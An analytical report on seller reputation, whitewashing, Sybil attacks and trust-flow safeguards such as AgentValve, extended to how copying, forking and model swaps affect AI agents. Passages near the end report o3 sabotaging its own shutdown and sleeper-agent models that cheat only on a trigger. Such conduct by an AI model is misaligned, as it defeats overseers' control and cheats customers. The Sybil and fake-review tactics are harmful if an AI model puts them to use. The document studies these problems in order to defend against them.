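Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers' histories and found that sales grew by 5% a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. If that decline lasted ten weeks, the seller's weekly sales would be about a quarter of what they would have been with continued growth. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage.

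Buyers may not have caused all of this decline. In an earlier version of the study, Cabral and Hortacsu model sellers as making less effort once their reputation has suffered, which would itself reduce sales and bring more complaints. That fits the deterrence condition, since a seller with a damaged reputation has less to protect.

Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and just before they left they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. The earlier version mentions that they might come back under a new identity, but an account's history can't show what its owner did after closing it. Some sellers may have decided to quit and stopped sending the goods, some may have given up because nobody would buy from them, and others may have been using up one name's reputation with the next name already prepared. Only the last group were whitewashers,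 but all three would produce the same pattern. In Wibral's laboratory, the experimenter could see who was behind each name. Identities there also tended to end with a loss for the buyer, and the sellers did come back under new ones.

### Firms that rename themselves

A business that renames itself may be easier to follow than an online account. In *Names and Reputations*, McDevitt (2011) studied residential plumbing firms and could tell those that changed their names from those that closed. A firm whose complaint record was one standard deviation above the average was 133.2% more likely to change its name. This is the most direct evidence that bad records lead real sellers to drop their names, though complaints may coincide with other reasons for a change, such as a new owner.

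Firms with longer track records were less likely to change their names or to close, as one would expect if an older name is worth more. Firms that had invested more in things specific to the firm, such as advertising, were more likely to change their names than to close. McDevitt also found that firms in small markets valued their reputations more than firms in large markets. One possible reason is that customers in a small town may recognise the plumber behind the new name.

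Some firms trade under several names at once. In a second study of plumbers, *"A" Business by Any Other Name*, McDevitt (2011) found that these firms received more complaints. Firms whose names began with an "A" or a number, a common way to get to the top of an alphabetical list, averaged more than five times as many complaints as other firms. They also charged higher prices and were more common in large markets. It isn't clear whether firms take extra names because customers complain, or whether firms that intend to give poor service choose several names from the start.

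No study published since 2020 seems to have measured how often sellers with bad records re-register on a large platform. Researchers would need data that connect accounts, such as bank details or addresses, and platforms rarely share these. Legal cases provide examples but don't show how common the practice is. In 2022, Ohio sued two home-improvement contractors. According to the Ohio Attorney General's *Name Changes Cannot Hide Deceit of Two Home-Improvement Contractors* (2022), they had a history of changing their companies' names to counter bad reviews.

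A more recent case involves many names used at once. The United States and Illinois sued after a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that a Chicago-area home-repair business had posed as thousands of local firms since at least 2018 and had taken tens of millions of dollars from well over 100,000 consumers. The addresses given for these firms included a donut shop, a wine bar and a fountain in a town square. A customer let down by one firm could have called the same business again under another name without realising it.

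### How this compares with the theory

We can use the two laboratory experiments to estimate roughly how much of the benefit of reputation remains when people can drop or hide their names. The last column shows the gain with free name changes or hiding, divided by the gain with permanent names.

| Measure | Anonymous | Names free to drop or hide | Permanent names | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
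| Wibral: points sent | 5.16 | 6.00 | 7.04 | 45% |
| Wibral: buyer's profit | 16% | 36% | 61% | 44% |
| Kamei: cooperation, group records | 33.4% | 57.4% | 76.0% | 56% |
| Kamei: cooperation, private records | 33.4% | 29.7% | 61.6% | None |

With ratings or records that everybody could see, people kept about half of the gain. These shares are imprecise, especially Wibral's, because the difference between erasable ratings and no ratings may be partly due to chance. In Friedman and Resnick's model, where anonymous players gain nothing, players with free names keep about 95% of the gain at 10% turnover. The games are too different for an exact comparison, but the experiments suggest one reason why people did worse than the model's players. Unlike the model's veterans, Wibral's buyers penalised newcomers too lightly to deter cheating, so they lost some trade with honest newcomers and dishonest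 ones still cheated them.

Buyers may have been lenient because they didn't want to treat a possibly innocent stranger as a thief, an explanation Wibral considers. On eBay too, buyers paid newcomers somewhat less but still bid for their postcards. The theory also leaves out people who behave well without an incentive. In the last round of Wibral's market, when a rating could no longer affect anything, 11 of the 34 sellers who received points still gave the buyer a profit of at least 50%. Sellers like these keep some trade going even when reputation is weak. Without them, buyers who were equally lenient toward newcomers would lose much more.

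## Can one agent fake a good record with many names?

In Wibral's laboratory market, sellers could erase a bad record but could get a good one only from real buyers. On an open platform, a seller can also register a few dozen accounts and use them to pose as satisfied customers. This is called a Sybil attack, and it works because people who read twenty good reviews assume that twenty different customers wrote them.

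Platforms can't reliably check by themselves that each identifier belongs to a different party. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that they need a trusted authority to vouch for this. The paper concerns networks that store copies of a file on several computers in case one fails or cheats. If those computers are really one machine using several names, the extra copies give no protection.

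Without an authority, members have to test newcomers themselves or rely on members they have already accepted. Over a network, two strangers can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with a hundred times that member's computing power can pass as a hundred members. Everyone must also take the test at the same moment. Otherwise, the attacker can use the same machine to pass under one name after another. Storage tests partly avoid this timing problem because members can keep asking for excerpts of data they gave a newcomer to store, but the test would take up most of the newcomer's disk.

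Relying on accepted members to vouch for newcomers has similar problems. Suppose a network admits any newcomer that five members vouch for. An attacker with five times the resources of the weakest member can pass the test under five names, which can then vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker as weak as the weakest member can get many names accepted if members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, it can approach them in groups of five, using a new name for each group, and get 200 names accepted.

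To prevent all this, members would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test all newcomers at the same time, and each newcomer would need more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. They are probably even less realistic for AI agents, whose principals can rent computing power by the hour.

Some systems depend implicitly on an authority. A network that identifies members by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses, and Douceur warns that an apparently unrelated change in how addresses work could remove the network's protection against one member using many names. An authority could instead certify that each account belongs to a different person, but open agent registries let anyone register without such a check.

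### Copying the network of ratings

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric scoring rule can resist Sybil attacks, so a platform that can't identify false reviewers can't rely on such a rule to stop them. A rule is symmetric, as Traupman explains, if relabelling the participants leaves the scores unchanged. It uses only the pattern of ratings and gives no identifier special treatment. Giving more weight to reviewers who are themselves well rated, much as the PageRank algorithm gives more weight to links from important web pages, doesn't solve the problem if the rule is still symmetric.

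Suppose a market scores its 500 members using only the pattern of ratings among them, and the member with the best score is an honest translator. A cheat registers 500 new identifiers and has them rate one another exactly as the real members have. Every real member now has a double with the same pattern of ratings, so the translator and the translator's double must get the same score. The cheat owns that double and so shares first place without having served any customers.

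An attacker rarely needs that many names. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, under which every symmetric rule fails in some network even if the attacker can add only one identifier. The only exception is a useless rule that ignores the ratings and gives everybody the same score.

Requiring proof of payment for each rating offers limited protection, because a cheat can send payments between its own identifiers and lose only the transaction fees. Ignoring recently registered identifiers doesn't solve the problem either, because the cheat can register them early and wait.

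### Measuring trust from one buyer outward

The copying argument fails if scores are based on a particular observer's connections. A buyer who has dealt with the real translator, or with people who know the translator, has no such connection to the double. Cheng and Friedman describe scoring rules of this kind, based on paths or flows of trust, and give conditions under which the rules resist Sybil attacks.

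In a flow-based rule, each link from one party to another has a capacity, the amount of trust that the first party extends to the second. A buyer's trust in a seller is the *maximum flow*, the most trust that can pass from the buyer to the seller without exceeding any link's capacity. A *cut* is a set of links that every path from the buyer to the seller must cross, and the flow can't exceed the total capacity of those links.

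Suppose a seller has three real reviews from Ada, Ben and Cal, whom the buyer knows. The seller then creates ten false reviewers.

| Reviewer | Rating of seller | Buyer's trust in reviewer | Reviewer's trust in seller | Flow to seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 | $30 | $10 | $10 |
| Ben | 2 | $20 | $5 | $5 |
| Cal | 1 | $25 | $0 | $0 |
| Each false reviewer | 5 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |

The false reviews raise the seller's average rating from 2.0 to about 4.3, but the maximum flow stays at $15 because neither the buyer nor anyone the buyer trusts has a link to the false reviewers. To raise the flow, the seller has to gain the trust of someone honest. If one of the false reviewers does a real job for Ada and she extends it $20 of trust, the flow rises to $35.

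The seller can also gain by harming a rival. Suppose a buyer trusts a seller for $5 and a rival for $3, and the seller trusts the rival for $5. The rival's flow is $8, but if the seller withdraws its trust, the rival falls to $3 and the seller moves ahead. Loiseau therefore lists maximum flow as a rule under which Sybil attacks can't raise an agent's score but can improve its rank. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe it as protecting both score and rank, but this example supports Loiseau. PathRank, which ranks agents by the shortest path of trust from the observer, avoids the problem. If the rival is closer to the buyer than the seller is, the shortest path to the rival can't run through the seller.

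Stannat and colleagues identify a larger weakness in maximum flow. The seller in the table can extend unlimited trust to its ten false reviewers and have them offer services too. Each reviewer then also has a flow of $15 from the buyer, because the same trust passes through the seller to all of them. If the buyer treats each $15 as a separate limit, the eleven identifiers can take $165 in total, and adding more names raises that total without limit. A safe rule has to cap their combined total.

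### How AgentValve caps losses

In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) apply such a cap to markets where AI agents choose and pay service providers without a person checking each one. They designed it for open registries such as ERC-8004, where one top rating typically costs less than six cents to submit and can lift the median rated agent past a trust threshold.

The buyer's agent looks for paths of trust with enough free capacity to cover the payment. A program on a blockchain then checks these paths, sends the money directly to the provider, and reserves the same amount of capacity on every link in the paths. Other payments can't use that capacity until the buyer gives feedback or a deadline passes. Positive feedback releases the capacity and creates a direct link from the buyer to the provider, worth the amount paid. Neutral feedback, or no feedback by the deadline, releases the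 capacity without creating a link, and negative feedback permanently destroys the capacity.

Suppose the buyer in the table pays the seller $8 along the path through Ada. Until the buyer gives feedback, only $7 of the original $15 is available for further payments. If the buyer complains, Ada's link to the seller falls from $10 to $2 and the buyer's link to Ada falls from $30 to $22, so the buyer also trusts Ada's judgment less. If the buyer is satisfied, the $8 becomes available again and the new direct link raises the limit to $23.

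Zhang and colleagues prove that the amount honest agents can lose to dishonest ones at any moment is at most the total capacity of the links from the honest group to the dishonest group. Creating more names inside the dishonest group can't raise this total. Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* instead describes a protocol that limits the damage done by each malicious user, which protects less well when one party can register as a thousand users.

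AgentValve doesn't overcome Douceur's impossibility result. It can't detect which identifiers belong to the same party, and it starts from designated agents, called TrustRoots, that are assumed to be honest. It also limits losses at any one moment, but not total losses over time. A seller can earn more trust through honest sales before cheating, and if a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the seller can use the same capacity to steal again.

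Dishonest buyers can also abuse the system by making false complaints that destroy trust between honest agents. This requires trust from their own identifiers into the honest group, which they can create only by paying honest providers and giving positive feedback. AgentValve also limits the length of each trust path, and with a limit of 16 links, each dollar paid to honest providers can destroy at most $15 of trust between honest agents. However, a provider may refund the payment, so an attack could cost less. A buyer can also keep capacity reserved by withholding feedback until the deadline and then reserving it again.

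### The evaluation

To test the cap, Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from Ethereum payments made between January and August 2026. It included 1,055 owners of registered agents, joined by 1,628 links with a median capacity of about $12. They then added up to 10,000 false identifiers to dishonest parts of the network. Under two comparison rules, which set payment limits according to the number or value of good reports, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of identifiers, so it was 10,000 times as large with 10,000 identifiers as with one. Under AgentValve, the possible loss stayed the same regardless of how many identifiers they added.

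The result confirms that the cap works as the proof predicts, but the size of the advantage depends on how the researchers set up the comparison. They gave both rules the same limit as AgentValve for one identifier and let it grow linearly. A real platform could reduce the attacker's gain by setting a maximum payment per seller or ignoring reviewers with no history. Every past payment in the network also counts as having satisfied the buyer, which probably overstates the trust.

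The direct cost of using AgentValve is modest for ordinary purchases. When the buyer already has a direct link to the provider, a payment costs about 4 to 21 cents to process, roughly three times as much as a plain token transfer. A single path of eight links costs about 11 to 56 cents, and eight separate paths of that length cost about $0.67 to $3.36. Repeat customers would usually pay the lowest of these costs, and 87% of the payments in the data were between owners who had already traded in the same direction. But even four cents is too much for an agent that buys data for a fraction of a cent per request.

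### Honest agents without connections

Honest agents lose more from rejected payments. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 payments between randomly chosen pairs in the Ethereum network, none larger than the median link. The table shows the results under three limits on the number and length of the paths a payment could use.

| Limits | Accepted | Rejected because of the limits | Too little trust on any route |
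|---|---|---|---|
| One path of up to 2 links | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Four paths of up to 6 links | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| Eight paths of up to 10 links | 50% | 6% | 44% |

Even the most generous limits blocked half the payments, and the researchers tested only pairs with at least one path between them. Fewer than 2% of possible pairs in the whole network had a path, so the test understates the problem. Agents don't choose partners at random, so real buyers would have a path to their chosen seller more often than that, but most buyers could not reach most sellers. In simulated networks where each agent had six outgoing links, AgentValve accepted nearly all payments under generous limits. Zhang and colleagues expect acceptance to improve as the market grows, but this will happen only if agents also become better connected.

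The Ethereum network also depends heavily on a few links. Removing the most important link cut off about 12% of the connected pairs, and removing the most important 1% of links cut off 36%. In a simulated network of 2,048 agents, removing the same share of links cut off less than 1% of pairs. An honest agent with a single connection could therefore lose access to most of its market because of a dispute between two strangers.

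A new provider has no incoming trust. It can buy some from a TrustRoot by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to the capacity it receives. A provider that pays $20 can make up to $20 of sales at a time to buyers who reach it through that TrustRoot. Each satisfactory sale frees the capacity again, so an honest provider pays only once. A cheat who steals $20 loses the capacity when the buyer complains and must pay another $20 to repeat the theft under a new name. This removes the profit from an immediate theft, provided the buyer complains in time. But an honest newcomer must also pay $20 before winning its first customer, and a TrustRoot can grant only a limited amount of capacity before someone replenishes its budget.

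### False praise makes a new name cheaper

Sybil attacks weaken the main deterrent to whitewashing, which is the income an agent loses while it builds a new record. In the earlier illustration, a patient agent that needed five periods to look established lost about $43. Suppose ten false reviews at six cents each reduce the wait to one period. The agent then loses $9.50 in income and pays 60 cents in fees, so it profits from any theft worth more than about $10.

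A cheat can do better by registering a new name and building up false reviews for it while the old name is still earning. If buyers believe the reviews, the new name can earn full income immediately after the theft, and the only remaining deterrent is the 60 cents the reviews cost.

No study seems to have measured how much false praise speeds up a real whitewasher's return, and the evidence on genuine praise is mixed. The gap between new players and sellers with slightly good ratings in Wibral's experiment suggests that one convincing false review might have been worth almost 2 points per trade. On eBay, however, the first few positive ratings did not visibly shrink the discount on the new postcard accounts. If buyers there wanted hundreds of ratings, a few false ones would have helped little. But software can produce hundreds almost as easily as ten, so requiring longer records mainly slows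 down sellers who have to earn them.

False reviewers also benefit when new names are easy to create. A platform can give less weight to reviewers who have praised known cheats, but this does little if their owner can replace them the same day. Buyers who learn to expect this may distrust all short records and all unfamiliar reviewers. Honest newcomers then need longer to become established, while cheats can meet the higher standard by posting more false reviews.

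Measuring trust from the buyer outward stops praise from false reviewers from helping a new name. The seller in the table would have to earn links from Ada, Ben or other honest people again, or buy capacity from a TrustRoot. Starting over would therefore lose the seller some income, but it still wouldn't attach the old record to the new name. The seller can steal $15, leave the complaints with the old identifier and return looking like any other newcomer.

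Before cheating under an established identifier, a seller can use it to extend trust to a second one, so that buyers can reach the second through the first. If the seller then does good work under the second identifier, satisfied buyers link to it directly. Those links remain after the seller steals under the first identifier and abandons it, so the second keeps a good record in which every rating is genuine.

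## What do copying, forking and updating do to an AI agent's reputation?

Customers of an AI agent may not know what they have been dealing with, because the model, the software around it, the running copy that took the job and the person who collected the money can each change while the others stay the same. By contrast, a human seller who prepares a second identifier before cheating is still one person, so customers who uncover the trick know whom to avoid.

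### What is the record about?

Most current agents run on a language model. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. A *model version* is a particular set of weights that a developer releases under a version name, and an *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own context and tasks. Whoever builds the agent adds standing instructions (the system prompt), a store of memories and tools. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) point out in *Dissociative Identity* that an operator can replace any of these parts separately while the agent keeps its public name, so a good record under that name could describe several different things.

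| Unit | What makes two deals the same agent's | What can change without affecting the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The same weights | Instructions, memory, tools and owner |
| Instance | The same running copy | Very little, but the copy may last for only one task |
| Character | The same trained personality | The weights that produce it |
| Agent with memory and tools | The same stored memory and code | The model that does the reasoning |
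| Cryptographic key | A signature from the same key | Everything behind the key |
| Principal | The same person or organisation | Every agent that the principal uses |

*The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) takes its name from a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share one root system. Felling one trunk leaves the others standing, so for some purposes the grove is better counted as 47,000 trees and for others as one organism. The post describes a similar ambiguity in AI, where people may use "an AI" to mean a single conversation, all conversations with one model, or a family of models that keeps its name through many updates. One model can also play several characters, and with enough data a developer could probably reproduce one character on a different model. The post advises researchers to check whether their conclusions hold under different assumptions about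 what the individual is.

Applying that check to reputation shows that informing buyers and deterring cheating may require attaching records to different things. To inform buyers, the record should follow whatever produces the conduct, which is mainly the weights, instructions, memory and tools. To deter cheating, it should follow whoever decides to cheat and would lose the income, which is often the principal. A plumber who works alone fills both roles, so a record under one name serves both purposes.

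Researchers define the agent differently for different purposes. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reviews a debate over whether the welfare of instances, characters or models might matter. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), an engineering paper, treats an agent's identity, memory and code as lasting and the model as a replaceable resource. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) uses the same division to test whether an agent keeps to its declared self-description when the model changes. The test doesn't cover who controls the agent, so an agent could pass while working for a new owner.

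Open registries mostly rely on keys to identify agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an agent as an identifier, keys, declared capabilities, a degree of autonomy and a reference to a model, which may be opaque. A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved a payment, but not which model's output led to it. Hu and colleagues note that ERC-8004 likewise ties an agent's identity to a wallet address, so the operator can change the agent's software and keep its ratings. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), older scoring methods such as EigenTrust assume fairly stable identities and don't deal with replaced code or with agents whose behaviour differs from one kind of task to another.

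### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the instance that approved the connection.

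Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that an investigator would have to establish. *Thin identity* connects an act to the human principal behind it, and *thick identity* picks out the AI agent that did it, meaning an entity or group of entities with stable, coherent goals. They argue that thin identity isn't enough because the principal may be out of reach, unable to pay, or unable to predict what the agent would do despite taking reasonable care. Similarly, employers are liable for some of what their employees do, but the law also punishes an employee who commits murder at work.

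One example of thick identity is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, blaming Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to everything while Betty keeps the proceeds. To deter the twins, a court must punish Betty alone if their goals are separate, and both twins if their goals are shared.

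Bad ratings pose the same problem. Suppose one of 100 copies steals a payment. If the copies share a goal, marking down only the thief barely hurts them, because the other 99 keep their clean records. If their goals are separate, marking down all 100 punishes 99 that did nothing wrong. It also gives each copy less reason to behave well, because its record depends mostly on what the others do.

It is hard to tell which case applies. Copies may work in swarms or with other companies' models, appear and vanish within minutes, and change piece by piece, and their behaviour may not reveal their goals. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When researchers added a sentence saying that the computer held the only copy of the model, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues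 infer that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. The result gives some support to that inference, but the added sentence also meant that the model would never run again, which may have just made the shutdown more prominent.

Hu and colleagues doubt that a bad rating can discipline an AI agent. The model's weights stay fixed while it works, so once its context is gone, it keeps no lesson from a penalty unless the operator saves one in memory, which the operator can also erase. But deterrence depends on what an agent expects, and a thief can fear a penalty without ever having suffered one. An operator can describe the consequences of a bad rating in every instance's instructions. Arbel and colleagues expect capable agents to respond to such consequences because they already change course when a tool fails or a method proves too slow. It is uncertain how reliably they do so,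 and Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models failed to develop stable strategies over repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

The disagreement matters less when a principal chooses how the agent behaves and depends on its earnings, because the principal then stands to lose income. Hu and colleagues accept that today's services have operators who can bear the consequences, but they expect this to become less common as agents hire other agents and some keep running without a principal.

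### Many copies under one name

If an operator runs many copies under one name, the identifier lasts and buyers can see the whole record. But the name's future business may not be worth more than the copies could gain by cheating together. In the earlier illustration, a patient agent that needed five periods to establish a new name lost about 43 by cheating. If each copy can gain 1 by cheating and all of them can cheat at once, the total possible gain equals the number of copies.

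| Copies | Gain if all cheat at once | Loss if income stays the same | Loss if income grows with the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 43 | 43 |
| 10 | 10 | 43 | 430 |
| 100 | 100 | 43 | 4,300 |

If 100 copies together earn only what one did, a name worth 43 no longer deters them from cheating. But if each copy brings in as much business as the original did, the name is worth 4,300, and its value relative to the gain from cheating is the same as for a single copy. An agent that has grown steadily to 100 copies may therefore be no more tempted to cheat than a small one.

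The danger comes from a sudden increase in the number of copies. An operator that has always run one copy can start 99 more, take prepaid orders through all of them and deliver nothing. Suppose each copy can steal 1 an hour and the first complaint appears after a day. One copy steals 24, which is less than the 43 it loses, but 100 copies steal 2,400. Dishonest eBay sellers have also taken many orders before disappearing, but a person has limited time to negotiate with customers or send them convincing drafts, while an operator with enough computing power can do this with all of them at once.

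The operator still has to find 100 customers, and some may notice that the agent is unusually busy. A cap on the total amount at risk under one name, such as AgentValve's, also works no matter how many copies share the name. A limit on each transaction would not help, because the copies can split the theft into small payments.

Copies can also rebuild a reputation faster. Gatta and colleagues distinguish a reputation's level (how good the ratings are) from its maturity (how much evidence supports them). Requiring a mature record slows a cheat that handles one job at a time. Hu and colleagues warn of *speed washing*, in which an agent completes many small deals at machine speed, builds a record within hours and then exploits it in one valuable deal.

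Suppose buyers fully trust any name with 500 good deals. One copy completing 100 deals a period needs five periods to reach that number, but 100 copies sharing a name need only a twentieth of a period. If each copy normally earns 10 a period, the 100 copies together earn 1,000, so starting again under a new name costs them about 50, instead of 4,300 for a five-period wait. Stealing 100 is therefore profitable, even though the name's income has grown with the number of copies. This assumes that a new name can attract customers that quickly. A platform could require several months of good conduct instead, but that would delay honest newcomers just as much, and a cheat could register the next name in advance.

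A copy that exists for a single task has no future business of its own, so it has a reason to protect the shared name only if it cares what the other copies earn or follows instructions from someone who does.

### Separate names, forks in reserve and mergers

An operator can also give each of 100 copies its own name. Each record may be accurate, but buyers can't see that all the records belong to the same agent. Buyers who see a complaint against one copy won't know to be wary of the other 99, so the condition that others can observe the agent's conduct fails. The copies can also pose as one another's satisfied customers.

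However, buyers shouldn't treat all agents that share a model as copies of one agent. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that most of the agents it covered relied on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A complaint about one of these agents may reveal a weakness that others share, or it may concern instructions or tools that only one company uses.

A *fork* is a copy of an agent that then develops separately from the original. An operator can give a fork its own name and let it earn a good record before the original steals. The operator can then trade through the fork without facing the newcomer penalty, so the original's lasting identifier no longer makes the operator bear the consequences of the theft. A human dealer could also prepare a second account in advance, but would have to divide the working day between the two. A fork starts with all of the original's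 skills and knowledge of customers, and both agents can work full time.

An operator with a fork in reserve can still lose income by stealing under the original name. If there is enough work for both names, the operator loses the original's income until another fork replaces it. If they compete for the same customers, the fork picks up much of the original's business, so the operator loses little. Forking is therefore most dangerous in a crowded market, where another honest name would have added little to the operator's income.

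Outsiders may be able to copy a trusted agent too. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that people can reproduce a machine-learning model's functions by repeatedly querying it. They warn that such a copy could benefit from resembling the original, and call this *fork laundering*. The research doesn't show that buyers trust an unknown agent because it behaves like a familiar one. Imitating the original's public name might be easier than copying its behavior.

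Merging forks creates a different problem, because their records must be combined. Suppose one fork cheated in 1% of its 1,000 deals and another in 9% of its 1,000. Their combined rate is 5%, which describes neither fork. If the operator then keeps only the better fork's instructions, it doesn't describe the merged agent either. Keeping only the better fork's name would leave 90 cheated customers with complaints against a name no longer in use. In either case, the remaining identifier no longer links past conduct to the agent that continues.

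*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* separates memory from authority, so two copies may have identical memories while only one has permission to continue as the original. This can determine which copy may use the old key, but not who should answer for what the forks did before. The paper says that agents with several simultaneous copies will need an explicit policy for that.

### A different model behind the same name

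When a different model starts working under an old name, the record remains accurate but may no longer predict how the agent behaves. Hu and colleagues call this *config-swap laundering* when an operator does it to keep a good reputation. Even when the record no longer informs buyers, it can still deter cheating. If the principal keeps the name and relies on its income, it loses business when the replacement is bad, just as a restaurant does when it replaces a good cook with a poor one. Deterrence weakens if the principal plans to use up the name's reputation, or if customers notice the difference so slowly that the savings from the swap exceed the lost business.

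The principal may not know about the change either. Many agents use a model through an *endpoint*, an online address run by a model provider. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says providers update weights, safety policies and the systems that run the model without changing the endpoint. It recommends that businesses write down how the model must behave and automatically block any update that fails their tests. A principal who would lose income from a bad update has good reason to do this.

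*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that results on several tasks had changed considerably. They also found that the same version sometimes gave a different answer when they repeated a question, in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, so a single different answer is weak evidence of an update.

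A more recent comparison found a much larger change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 in long conversations in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of a similar test run shortly after the model's launch that August. Under the same model name, harmful behaviours had been about ten times as common as helpful ones in August, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Different researchers ran the two tests, so their procedures could explain some of the difference, but ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes that less likely. A bad rating from August would have been unfairly low by October.

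Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured how often models served through APIs change in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and looked for lasting shifts in the probabilities that the model assigned to its next word or word fragment. The table shows the results for three providers. Tracking time is the sum of the periods for which they followed each endpoint.

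| Provider | Endpoints | Tracking time | Changes found | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 years | 9 | 2.2 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 years | 2 | 1.3 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 years | 11 | 0.8 |

If changes arrive at random at these rates, a one-year record has about an 89% chance of spanning at least one change at Fireworks and a 55% chance at Chutes. Many of these changes may not matter to customers, because the method can detect a single step of further training and also detects new hardware or software. But customers can't tell from an agent's ratings whether a change was trivial.

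An unannounced change can also be unauthorised. Chauvin and colleagues report three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. The altered prompt could change Grok's behaviour without any change to its weights. Two of the incidents were publicly blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Other tests suggest that some providers don't serve the model they advertise. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models because their responses differed from what the advertised model should produce. A provider may have compressed the model or changed its settings, so the audit doesn't prove fraud in all 11 cases. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that endpoints for the same model could give distinguishable answers.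 For each model, the two endpoints compared had different providers and ran at different numerical precision, and either factor could explain the difference. A record for the named model would not fully describe either provider's service.

A dishonest provider has reason to switch models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines providers that send a small share of requests to a cheaper model, which saves money but leaves most responses unchanged. If the advertised model fails on 2% of jobs, the cheaper one fails on 20%, and the provider uses the cheaper one for 5% of requests, the overall failure rate rises only from 2% to 2.9%. An agent that relies on this provider would receive slightly worse ratings, and neither its customers nor its principal could easily tell why.

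### Deletion after the act

An operator can delete an instance as soon as it has stolen a payment, so a bad rating has no effect on that instance. Hu and colleagues add that removing the offender doesn't protect anyone if its operator can start an identical instance within seconds. Deletion can also destroy evidence. In the story by Arbel and colleagues, the open-source agents might have shown who authorised the connection, but someone had shut them down months earlier.

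How much ending an instance weakens reputation depends on what remains afterward. If the principal keeps the name, the bad rating stays with it and the principal loses business, just as an employer does over a dishonest employee who has already left. If the principal also drops the name, this is ordinary whitewashing, except that the logs and memories that could have linked the old name to the next one may be gone too.

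### When copies give one another away

Copies that behave alike can make cheating easier to discover. Suppose an agent cheats at random in 1% of its deals and every victim complains. The chance of no complaint in n deals is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at about 69 deals. A single agent that completes one deal a day takes about 69 days to reach that point, while 100 copies working at the same rate under one name reach it within a day. If only one victim in four complains, it takes about 277 deals, which the copies complete in less than three days.

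Sharing a record also protects customers better than judging each agent separately. If 100 unrelated agents each cheat 1% of the time, each one is exposed only after it cheats someone. If the agents are copies and customers know it, one victim's complaint is a warning about all 100. An honest agent can make a mistake, so one complaint isn't proof, but further deals will soon show whether the problem recurs. Copies also build a shared record quickly, which helps honest newcomers. An agent that cheated in 1% of its deals would have only about a 5% chance of completing 299 without a complaint, and 100 copies complete that many in three days.

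The calculation fails if cheating depends on the situation. Hu and colleagues cite experiments with *sleeper agents*, models that misbehave only when a particular trigger appears and still do so after safety training meant to remove the bad behaviour. If all the copies cheat only on payments above $1,000, customers can't detect this from thousands of smaller, honest deals. If all the copies start cheating after a certain date, there is no early victim to warn other customers.

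Even without such triggers, copies with different instructions and memories may behave differently. Hu and colleagues cite one experiment in which giving a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In another, therapy-like and philosophical conversations made a model drift from its usual character about seven times as fast. *AgentProv* found that different system prompts could cause a text-based test to wrongly indicate that an honest provider was using the wrong model.

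Some faults spread to all copies of a model through its weights. Hu and colleagues describe research in which training a model to write insecure code without telling users also made it misbehave on unrelated prompts. Copies of that model could share the fault even if they did different jobs.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* allows a rough comparison between changing a model's settings and replacing the model. Its audit produces two scores for how detectable a change is, both close to zero when nothing has changed. Switching a model from minimal to high reasoning effort gave scores of 0.14 and 0.61, while replacing the model gave 0.53 and 0.78. Changing settings can therefore have a noticeable effect, though a smaller one than replacing the model. The scores are based on the text of answers, so they don't show whether the copies would be equally honest.

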